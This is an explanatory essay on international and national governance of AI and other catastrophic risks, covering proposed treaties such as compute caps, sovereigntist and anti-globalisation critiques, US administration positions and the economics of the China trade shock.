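Fear of a rival adds to the pressure to proceed despite the risk. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom suspects that if the calculations had left a 1% chance, and settling the matter had required another ten years, they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first.

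Customers like reliable products, so competition rewards companies for preventing failures that customers see often. But customers would struggle to tell a company with a 5% annual risk of catastrophe from one with a 0.1% risk, because even the riskier company would go about 20 years, on average, without one. Critics can reply that a disaster could ruin the company that caused it, and that several leading developers have adopted safety measures that no law required. However, Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well the voluntary measures work in the long term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even a company that sincerely wants to be careful cannot credibly promise to remain so without outside enforcement.

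### Weakest links, best shots and combined efforts

The number of countries that must join an agreement depends on the kind of danger. The economist Scott Barrett studies global public goods, which are benefits available to people everywhere once anyone supplies them and which do not run out as more people enjoy them. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) describes the three kinds of global public goods that Barrett identifies.

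A best-shot good needs only one capable country. For example, a system to deflect asteroids would make everyone safer, whichever country built it. An aggregate-effort good, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depends on the sum of what countries do, so a country as small as Monaco could stay out without much effect. A weakest-link good, such as eradicating polio, needs every country, because the disease can return to the rest of the world as long as it survives anywhere.

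Smallpox eradication faced the same difficulty. In 1960 a World Health Organization conference urged all affected countries to coordinate their eradication campaigns, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes, which put their neighbours' success at risk. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, dedicated funding from 1967 was critical in persuading countries to do more. The careful countries can sometimes pay the least careful country to improve, which limits its sovereignty much less than an order would.

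Protection against accidents comes close to being a weakest-link good. Suppose ten producers work on the same dangerous technology, and each independently has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that all ten get through the year safely is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.0%, so the total risk is about 1.0% a year.

If one producer is careless and has a 5% risk, the chance of a safe year falls to 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 94.1%, and the total risk rises to about 5.9%. Even if the other nine eliminated their own risks, the total would still be 5%, whereas bringing the careless producer up to the common standard would cut it to about 1%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 45% with the careless producer and just under 10% if all ten are careful.

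Real accidents may not be independent. If producers all copy the same flawed technique, they may fail together or not at all, which makes the chance of at least one accident in a year lower than the sum. A race increases that chance by raising the individual risks. If the careless producer's speed frightened the other nine into cutting their tests, and their risks rose to 0.5% each, the chance of at least one accident would be about 9.2%.

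A single laboratory with poor containment could be enough to cause a catastrophe with engineered biology. AI has fewer potential sources of catastrophe because few firms can train the most capable models. An AI agreement could leave out a country such as Monaco for now, provided that the country did not attract data centres that others had turned away.

Research into making AI safe is more of a best-shot good, because one team could find a method and publish it for everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international project with exceptional computing power, partly because such public goods tend to be underfunded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors gain from collaborating on some of this work. But the method would protect everyone only if even the least careful developer used it.

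### Developers beyond the reach of national law

Britain can close a dangerous laboratory in Leeds but not one in another country. Large economies have more influence abroad, because foreign firms want to sell to their customers and buy their technology. This influence is the best objection to the fourth step, and it is a serious one for products. The objection is weaker for dangers that can arise before anything is offered for sale, such as a pathogen escaping or a developer losing control of a model. Strict national rules may also lead firms to move their work abroad, which Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage.

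In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. These are rough guesses by supporters of a treaty. A two-year delay could be valuable, but a delay is all that the leading countries could get by regulating only their own firms.

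### From a shared danger to binding rules

Even if the first four steps hold, governments might do better with voluntary cooperation or with rules among a few countries. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton want more than that. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), they call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from the heads of technology companies.

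The warnings alone do not show that a treaty is the right remedy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues at length for the danger but much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert it, or that one should be adopted now.

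One reason to make rules binding is that governments change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that new leaders often abandon their predecessors' safety policies, which makes long-term cooperation very difficult. A defender of national authority would answer that elections are meant to let voters change policy. Both points are right, and whether a rule should be binding depends on how much harm a country could do to others by abandoning it.

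Bengio and colleagues list both benefits and drawbacks of international coordination. Without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harm from abroad, firms that relocate, and incompatible standards that split markets or weaken safety measures. Some also lack the capacity to regulate well. But coordination constrains sovereignty, can take years to negotiate, and leaves countries less able to adapt rules to their own institutions.

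Uniform rules also reduce experimentation, which is a serious loss while nobody knows which AI rules work best. If every country adopts the same poor safety test, none can demonstrate a better one. A common minimum would avoid some of this loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that countries can close the gaps between their laws without making the laws identical.

A harder problem is that countries may fail to keep an agreement that all of them need. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) found that coordination typically collapses when countries are unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lies, whereas uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

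Suppose disaster strikes once the world's total emissions pass 100 units, and the total is already 100. A country that emits one more unit brings disaster on itself, so it has a strong reason to stop. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit adds only a 1% chance of disaster, and the country may decide the profit is worth it. Other countries reason the same way, and the total keeps rising.

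AI resembles the second case. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. A treaty can still set a limit, but a country that exceeded it would not necessarily suffer a disaster, so inspections and sanctions would have to deter violations.

Bostrom argues against waiting for clearer evidence, because agreements can take decades while a new danger might give only days or hours of warning. He points out that both superpowers recognised the risk of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), however, suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Bostrom's argument is most persuasive for inspection bodies, which take years to build. Governments could set one up early and leave its strictest powers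 unused until they had better evidence.

### Proposed agencies and treaties

The mildest proposals would place AI under the United Nations. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published its framework through a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The group wants widely accepted standards, a voice for every country and more equal access to AI. The framework also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking, which suits China, the main target of American controls on AI chips.

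The UN General Assembly has already created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026. These bodies can help governments agree on the facts, but they cannot stop anyone from training a model.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system with stronger enforcement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than individual firms, based on whether national regulators enforced those standards. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A government could still decline to join, but its firms would lose customers abroad and could lose access to the chips.

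The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, works in a similar way. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited emissions only in 38 wealthy countries and let the others benefit without contributing. Barrett attributes much of the difference in results to how the treaties were designed. Anomaly objects that Montreal was also far cheaper to obey, because industry had inexpensive substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. By that reasoning, certification might succeed if the standards cost developers little, but trade sanctions might not be enough to sustain a ban on the most profitable models.

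Certification would also make safety rules conflict with trade rules. A WTO member that refused products because they came from an uncertified country would be treating its trading partners unequally, so it would need to rely on the general exceptions or the security exception.

Other proposals borrow from nuclear inspection. States that accept full safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the declarations, and the agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of a similar agency for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts rules for a worldwide limit on the computation developers may use, and takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors would have to track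 chips and calculations instead of uranium. Theft would be harder to detect than it is with uranium, because a model can be copied without anything going missing from the stock.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose goes furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using current AI. The agreement would work as follows:

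- **Training:** A training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could carry out smaller ones freely.
- **Chips:** Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how owners used them. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
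- **Research:** Members would ban work on better training methods that led towards superintelligence, and work that made cheating easier. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

The training limit is strict enough to outlaw a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because better methods let developers get more from the same amount of computation. The restrictions on research are meant to slow these improvements, which would otherwise gradually make a fixed limit ineffective. But banning certain ideas is much more intrusive than banning large data centres, and would be harder to enforce.

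Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million would probably reject the agreement.

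The agreement would also reach countries that never accepted it. At first the United States and China would be the only members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join for security and access to AI, but they propose sanctions against holdouts and action to "disrupt" superintelligence projects if necessary. A related draft treaty, reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, would require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such projects in non-member states. This makes sense in a weakest-link problem, because one country outside the agreement could endanger everyone inside it. But the usual defence of treaties, that countries exercise their sovereignty by joining them, would not apply to the countries under pressure, because they would not have consented.

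## The case for keeping authority with national governments

Scholars often use the term "sovereigntists" for people who want national governments to keep the final say over their own laws. Sovereigntists would object to enforcing an AI treaty against countries that never signed it, and many would also object to a treaty body that could make new rules for its members. Much of their theory comes from *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005), by the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin, and *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000), by the lawyer John Bolton, later Donald Trump's national security adviser. Both are Americans and were writing about war, human rights and courts.

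Sovereigntists make four arguments. Voters can remove a national government but not an international body. Countries with different rules can discover mistakes that a single rule would entrench. Rivals may sign a treaty and cheat. And nobody can escape a bad rule that applies everywhere.

### Laws that voters can change

Rabkin begins with the point that only a government may imprison people or send armed officers after them. He thinks the first purpose of sovereignty is to put that power under constitutional control. Americans who dislike a federal law can elect a Congress that will repeal it, but they cannot vote out a UN committee.

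He worries most about international law that expands without a vote. The UN Human Rights Committee, for example, suggested that parts of a human rights treaty could bind a country even if it had explicitly declined them when it ratified the rest.

Bolton cites an example from October 1999, when the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Clinton administration kept its own moratorium on testing, which the president had every right to do. But it justified the moratorium with a rule from the Vienna Convention, which the United States had not ratified either. Under that rule, countries should not undermine treaties they have signed and expect to ratify.

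Bolton also complains that international talks give campaigners a "second bite at the apple". A group that cannot win over its own legislature can help write a treaty and then return home with the backing of foreign governments. He has in mind the campaigners behind the 1997 convention against landmines. Critics on the left make a similar complaint about corporate lobbyists and trade agreements.

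One reply is that democracies already give power to people whom voters cannot remove, such as judges and central bankers. A parliament can take that power back, and it can leave a treaty too. In *The Need for Nations*, a New Republic review of a book by Rabkin, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asks why a treaty could not do what the European Union's treaties seem to have done, which is to give an international body some authority without creating a new sovereign above the members. Britain later showed that a country could leave the EU, though it took more than three years after the referendum. Nagel still agrees with Rabkin that governments lack a sound basis for giving up their authority over war and peace.

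A bigger problem for the argument is that governments answer only to their own voters. If a developer in California lost control of an AI model, people in Kenya could be harmed by the failure of American rules they had no vote on. A seat in a treaty body would give Kenya a small say, which is more than it has now. This objection applies only to harms that cross borders, so it leaves most regulation to national governments.

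### Many rules or one

In 1960 an American drug regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Doctors then discovered that it caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it, but few in the United States. If one global agency had approved the drug, Kelsey could not have kept it off the American market.

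Suppose ten countries each write their own rules for a new technology, and each independently has a 30% chance of making a serious mistake. The chance that all ten get it wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so at least one country will almost certainly have good rules for the others to copy. If all ten share one set of rules, written with the same skill, there is a 30% chance that they all get it wrong and have no better example to learn from. On average, three countries in ten start with bad rules either way, but when countries write their own rules, those that make mistakes can later learn from those that didn't.

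But variety also makes it very likely that at least one country gets it wrong. The chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, compared with 30% under the shared rules. Ten sets of rules are still much better than one for a drug like thalidomide, which mostly harmed people in the countries that sold it. But the higher chance of a mistake is a reason to prefer a common standard for a pathogen that could spread everywhere from one badly regulated laboratory.

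Countries also differ in what they want, and experiments will not settle those differences. Rabkin argues that people agree on abstract principles and then quarrel over what these require in practice. Catholic and Protestant rulers, for example, both claimed to defend a higher Christian law but fought each other for almost a century. Rabkin compares sovereignty to property, arguing that neighbours are more likely to live in peace if each decides what happens on their own land.

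At a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Russia's delegate made a similar objection to standards for "responsible" military AI. According to the UN transcript, he asked who would decide what counts as responsible and predicted it would be the same small group of countries. The question is fair, even though Russia has obvious reasons to dislike such standards.

### Rivals who sign and cheat

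A country that obeys a weapons treaty while its rival cheats may be worse off than with no treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

Rabkin adds that even honest governments judge the same threat differently. A country that expects an attack will accept more risk and expense to prevent it than one that hopes to stay out of the war. After the Second World War the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union insisted on building its own, and Britain, France and China followed. Other governments may have deplored the spread of these weapons but mostly did little to stop it. Rabkin doesn't think an international army would help, because one strong enough to stop aggressors could become a tyranny, and one held back by vetoes or lack of money would be useless.

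This history also counts against letting each country decide for itself, because that is largely how nuclear weapons spread. A rival that would cheat on a treaty would probably also build the weapon without one, and could then do so openly. The risk of cheating is a good reason to reject a treaty if honest members would give up something vital and inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat in time, but a poor reason if members would be wise to stop the banned activity anyway.

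National control offers little protection against some foreign dangers. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic that starts with a biological weapon made abroad with AI's help, which American sovereignty would not keep out.

### No way out

People and companies that dislike their country's laws can sometimes move, and dissidents often publish from abroad what they cannot publish at home. If every country adopted the same bad law, going abroad would no longer help them escape it.

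Rabkin doubts that a world authority would stick to its original job. If it could protect countries from invasion, people would ask why it didn't also protect citizens from their own governments, and then why it didn't tackle the poverty and prejudice that lead to wars. He points to the UN, which began as a way to keep the peace and now also works on endangered ecosystems, tobacco and historical landmarks.

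Existing treaties leave national governments considerable authority. According to an essay in the online journal Law & Liberty, governments keep the right to terminate treaties, most human rights treaties let countries choose whether to accept international judges, and the WTO's security exception lets each country decide what its own security requires. WTO panels reject that reading of the security exception, and sovereigntists could cite this as an example of the growth in international authority that they fear.

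The most ambitious proposals, Bostrom's world of universal surveillance and MIRI's treaty against superintelligence, would fail if countries had a right to leave, so both depend on stopping people from escaping the rules. Supporters can rightly say that an escape route for dissidents is also one for a reckless laboratory. This is a good reason to keep any rule without an exit as narrow as possible.

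National sovereignty can also trap people. North Koreans cannot easily leave their country, and other governments don't free them by respecting its sovereignty. Rabkin agrees with John Locke that some governments are so murderous that removing them is worth the risk of anarchy.

### The treaties that sovereigntists accept

Neither Rabkin nor Bolton opposes treaties as such. Rabkin compares a sovereign state to a company, which deals with many partners but remains responsible for its own decisions. He accepts agreements that benefit both sides, provided each state can decide for itself when a commitment no longer binds it. According to Nagel in The New Republic, Rabkin's book gives rules on trade and on the treatment of prisoners of war as good examples. Governments obey these rules because others would retaliate if they didn't. But Rabkin is wary of the WTO because it can condemn an American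 law and get the government to change it.

Bolton calls the old GATT a classic "inter-national" agreement, meaning one between governments. In a 2016 column quoted in Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *I'm a big fan of globalization*, he warned against treating international bodies as interchangeable and used NATO as an example. NATO's members promise to help one another if attacked, but each decides what help to give.

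Another essay in Law & Liberty proposes that American courts not enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out, and that the president keep the main power to end it. In *Does Anyone Really Want a Parliament of Man?*, the law professor Anderson (2009) calls for "robust multilateralism among sovereigns" in place of global governance.

On these terms, the United States and China could agree to limit the size of AI training runs and inspect each other's data centres, as long as the Senate approved and either side could withdraw. Sovereigntists might think the deal unwise, but they would not object to it in principle. They would object to an agency that could tighten the limit by majority vote. This is a problem for AI rules, because a limit that only a new treaty could change might soon be out of date as training methods improved.

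Rabkin's version of sovereignty protects strong countries much better than weak ones. Writing partly about the invasion of Iraq, he insists that the United States must judge for itself when a foreign threat justifies war. By the same reasoning, a powerful country that feared a weaker one's AI project could attack without anyone's permission.

### The pandemic rules

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended them in June 2024, adding a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and commitments on finance and access to medical products. In July 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rejected the amendments. Kennedy's department said the changes would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions.

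The International Health Regulations define the World Health Organization's recommendations as non-binding advice, and governments have felt free to ignore them. In January 2020 the WHO advised against restricting travel because of the new coronavirus, and the next day the United States barred most foreign travellers coming from China.

WHO members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. The United States had already left the negotiations. Governments specified in the text that it gives the WHO's staff no "authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe the national and/or domestic laws" of a member. It also gives them no authority to order members to close borders, require vaccination or impose lockdowns.

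Sovereigntists have better grounds to object that amendments to the health regulations bind every country that does not reject them within a set period, in this case ten months. A government can therefore take on new duties by doing nothing, without a vote in its legislature. Governments can also find official advice hard to resist when opposition politicians and journalists quote it, even if it is not legally binding. A third objection is to the Pandemic Agreement's planned system for sharing pathogen samples, under which participating vaccine makers would set aside 20% of their production for the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

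None of this would take away American control over American law. A country could reasonably join and object to what membership requires, or stay out and accept less influence over what others report. Early warning matters a great deal to a country that cannot inspect foreign hospitals. Defenders of the American decision can answer that the old regulations already required governments to share information, and Chinese officials still delayed publishing the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020.

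### Real AI sovereignty

The second Trump administration has made sovereignty its main reason for rejecting international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council debate in September 2025. He favored relying on "the independence and sovereignty of nations" and warned that too much regulation could make AI a tool of tyranny.

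The United States was the only country to oppose the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. This was a change from Trump's first administration, which endorsed international AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS attributes the change to a belief that global governance would slow American companies and give China influence, and to doubts about large-scale risks. These arguments rest on American interests and would not persuade a country that feared the risks or bought its AI from China.

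In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to suit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He called a country truly sovereign in AI if it owns and uses the best technology available to help its own citizens. He thinks no country can realistically make every part of the technology itself, so he says countries should buy the best parts now (in his view, American ones), run them on domestic infrastructure and adapt them with local data and languages while their own companies develop.

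The administration is less hostile to voluntary cooperation. It endorsed the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit (Brookings, 2026). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*). He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

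Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly that September, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a shared framework to manage its risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), which also reported Trump's remarks. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

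These speeches overstate the power of the UN's current efforts. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied in 2025 that regulation would stay with sovereign governments. The American objection applies better to MIRI's treaty than to an annual discussion in Geneva.

For many poorer countries, the threat to sovereignty comes from foreign companies and the governments behind them. At the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Algeria's foreign minister said, according to the UN transcript, that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Critics say that a country's right to regulate a technology exists only in name if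 the country cannot make it, inspect it or do without it. Many developing countries therefore cited sovereignty as a reason to support the UN dialogue, where each of them has a seat. China uses a similar slogan, "equal AI sovereignty", according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Helberg answers that copying foreign technology would leave these countries further behind. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he imagines forty governments each paying for a national AI model in a market too small to support one. He recalls that the United States had no large maker of 5G mobile network equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and built profitable software on top of it.

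He is probably right about the waste. But the United States could choose among several 5G suppliers and had plenty of influence over the countries they came from. Kenya would have much less influence over an American AI company, and Washington could use export controls to cut off Kenya's supply. A government also learns little about how a model will behave by owning the data centre that runs it. Still, "only in name" is too strong, because Kenya can decide whether its hospitals may use a model and who pays when the model harms a patient, even if Kenya has no say in how the developer trains it.

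The administration also presses other governments to change their laws. Its agreement with Malaysia restricts demands for source code, and its officials have warned the EU against regulating AI further, as Nextgov reports. At home, Republicans in Congress sought a ten-year ban on states regulating AI, but the Senate rejected it, according to Common Dreams. These efforts are hard to reconcile with the claim that governance must be local.

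American officials could reply that sovereign states bargain and that Malaysia was free to refuse, but by that reasoning a treaty that threatens trade sanctions against countries with unsafe AI is also compatible with sovereignty. The inconsistency discredits the administration more than it discredits the case for national authority, because a Malaysian who wanted to inspect American models before they went on sale could cite Kratsios's New Delhi speech in support.

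## The case made by anti-globalisation movements

Campaigners on the left have argued since the 1990s that trade agreements move decisions from voters to corporations. Journalists called them the anti-globalisation movement, though many of them wanted more international rules to protect workers, farmers and the environment. The Canadian writer Naomi Klein told PBS (2001) that it was "a movement of movements", whose campaigns sometimes came together because they had a common target.

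Public Citizen, an American consumer group, feared that trade rules would weaken health and safety laws. The Third World Network, based in Malaysia, thought rich countries had written rules that would keep other countries poor. La Via Campesina, an international federation of small farmers and farm workers, wanted food kept out of trade agreements so that each country could decide how to feed itself.

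### From the investment treaty to Seattle

In 1995 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI). The agreement would have required governments that joined to treat foreign investors at least as well as local ones, and barred them from making foreign investors take local partners or hire local managers. Investors could have sued a government before an international tribunal if they thought it had broken these rules.

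Few people outside the talks had seen the text until a 147-page draft leaked in early 1997. The Global Nonviolent Action Database credits Tony Clarke, a Canadian campaigner, with getting a copy, adding his own comments and emailing it to groups around the world. Martin Khor of the Third World Network had alerted him to the negotiations. Khor (1998) recalled that most early objections came from developing countries, which had no part in writing the agreement but could have joined it later.

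In February 1998 more than 600 organisations from 67 countries called for talks on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) to stop until negotiators dealt with their concerns. Their statement, described in Public Citizen's *International Coalition Launches Campaign Against the MAI* (1998), objected that no country could withdraw for 20 years. This was an exaggeration, because the draft let a country leave after five years, though it would have protected existing investments for another 15.

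The OECD gave up on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in December 1998. The business scholar Alan Rugman blamed the campaigners, and in *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment* he accused one Canadian group of "misinformation and half truths". But *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Jackson, 1999), a briefing for the US Congress, described governments that were already badly divided. Canada and France wanted to exclude culture, the European Union wanted to keep preferences among its own members, and the United States wanted to exempt its subsidies. The campaign probably made a weak agreement impossible to defend, but it is less likely to have been able to stop one that governments badly wanted.

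Much the same is true of the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle. *The Battle of Seattle*, an account by IATP, a group that took part, reports that nearly 50,000 people came to protest. Some blocked the streets and delayed the opening. Governments approved none of the 802 proposals before them. The Wilson Center attributes the failure to disagreements among governments over labour standards, the environment and development.

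President Clinton angered poorer countries by asking for strong labour and environmental standards in WTO rules, which they saw as another way to hold them down, High Country News reported. The protesters disagreed about such standards too. American unions marching outside wanted labour standards, but the Third World Network didn't want the WTO to enforce them.

From 2001 many of these groups met at the World Social Forum, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as a rival to the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos. The forum's slogan was "another world is possible". Its charter does not let it take positions on behalf of everyone present, so participants did not have to agree on a single alternative.

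### What they say is wrong with trade rules

The most influential American critic was Lori Wallach, who directed Public Citizen's trade campaign. Her book *Whose Trade Organization?* and its pamphlet version probably sold more copies online than any other work on the WTO, according to Lee's *Reading the Seattle Manifesto*. She told PBS that the WTO's backers were using it to advance "an agenda we have beat and tied into knots in the U.S. Congress". John Bolton makes the same complaint about left-wing campaigners who go to treaty talks after losing at home.

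The WTO's patent rules are good evidence for her charge. In 1986 a group of large American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, formed a committee to get intellectual property into the next round of trade talks. The resulting WTO agreement requires members to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines, which many poorer countries had not previously allowed to be patented. Legislatures still had to approve the agreement, but they could only accept or reject the whole Uruguay Round package, and rejecting it meant staying out of the WTO.

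Wallach also argued that trade rules outrank democratic law. In *The WTO's Slow Motion Coup Against Democracy*, a 1999 interview in Multinational Monitor, she said a government had to change any health standard that did not have the smallest possible effect on trade, "regardless of how effective it is otherwise". This overstates the WTO's tests, which do not require a government to accept weaker protection. But she was right that officials have to consider trade effects before they know how a panel would rule.

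Campaigners in poorer countries worried more that their countries would become permanently dependent on foreign firms. Public Citizen's *The Alarming Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI)* gave the example of Sri Lanka, which could not have offered cheap loans to new local toy makers under the draft agreement without also offering them to Mattel and Hasbro. South Korea and Taiwan had favoured their own firms in this way while they industrialised. According to the Wilson Center, Nelson Mandela told a WTO meeting in 1998 that developing countries had been unable to ensure that "the rules accommodated their realities". Dani Rodrik, who wants to keep world trade open, makes a similar criticism.

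### Deglobalisation or different global rules

The Filipino sociologist Walden Bello called his alternative "deglobalisation", in a 2002 book of that name. He wanted countries to keep trading but to produce mainly for their own people instead of for export, to raise most of their investment at home, and to redistribute land and income so that poor people could afford what local firms made. Citizens would decide the main economic priorities, leaving less to markets.

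Bello also wanted to weaken the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. He thought replacing them with a single new institution would repeat the problem, so he preferred many smaller ones, including regional blocs, that could check each other. Producing mainly for the home market would be harder for small countries. Brazil has enough customers to support many industries, but a small island state would have expensive goods and little choice.

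Other campaigners wanted to keep the central institutions but change what they did. Alesha Daughtrey, an organiser for Public Citizen, told Eaton (2000) that international trade was inevitable and that she hoped to make the WTO more like a court. However, an editorial in the same issue of Multinational Monitor as Wallach's interview was headed "Dismantle the WTO".

Many of these groups also want a binding treaty on transnational corporations. In 2014, at the urging of Ecuador and South Africa, the UN Human Rights Council voted to start negotiating one. The treaty would make governments hold companies responsible for human rights abuses in their foreign operations, and give victims a way to sue. Most rich members of the council voted against starting the negotiations. Negotiators had not agreed on a text by the end of their eleventh session, in October 2025.

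A narrower agreement on factory safety has achieved more. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Over 200 clothing brands then signed a legally binding contract with international unions that let independent inspectors into the factories and required brands to stop buying from owners who refused repairs. The contract applied safety rules across borders, and unions helped run it. It worked partly because the brands could threaten to take their orders elsewhere, and nobody has comparable leverage over the companies that make the most capable AI models.

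### Agreement with nationalists

Nationalists who attack "globalism" often oppose the same agreements. American state Green parties and the Reform Party of Texas both supported the 1998 statement against the MAI. The Texas party was part of the party founded by Ross Perot, who had campaigned against the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Greens and the Reform Party could agree that governments should not negotiate in secret and that foreign investors should not have their own tribunals.

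Donald Trump gave these critics some of what they wanted. He left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and his replacement for NAFTA mostly got rid of the investor tribunals. Public Citizen's *Making NAFTA Worse* credits him with the change to the tribunals but criticises him for copying the Pacific agreement's digital chapter and cutting down its exceptions. *An interview with Lori Wallach* (Rockwell, 2023) observed that Wallach's once "extreme" views were by then also close to the Biden administration's.

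The two groups disagree about whose self-government matters. An American nationalist might welcome Malaysia's promise not to demand source code from American firms. Public Citizen objects to such promises whichever country makes them, because it thinks they protect technology companies from voters everywhere. On a page that carries *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), it attributes Trump's election victories partly to "working people's real frustrations" with the global economy, but says his trade policy serves himself and his billionaire allies.

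### The China shock

Economists long expected that American workers who lost their jobs to imports would find new ones fairly quickly. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those that made the kinds of goods China was starting to export, such as furniture, with those that didn't. Because a boom in American demand could also have raised imports, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of its growing capacity.

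An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points over a decade. Autor and his colleagues attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or roughly 1.5 million jobs, to Chinese competition. In a 2016 paper with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs across the whole economy between 1999 and 2011. This larger estimate includes jobs at suppliers and at local businesses whose customers had less to spend.

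Later research suggests the national loss was smaller. The original method compares places, so it misses benefits that reach all of them, such as cheaper goods. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that jobs created by growing American exports offset much of the loss. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro modelled the whole economy and estimated the loss at about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, with a small overall gain for Americans.

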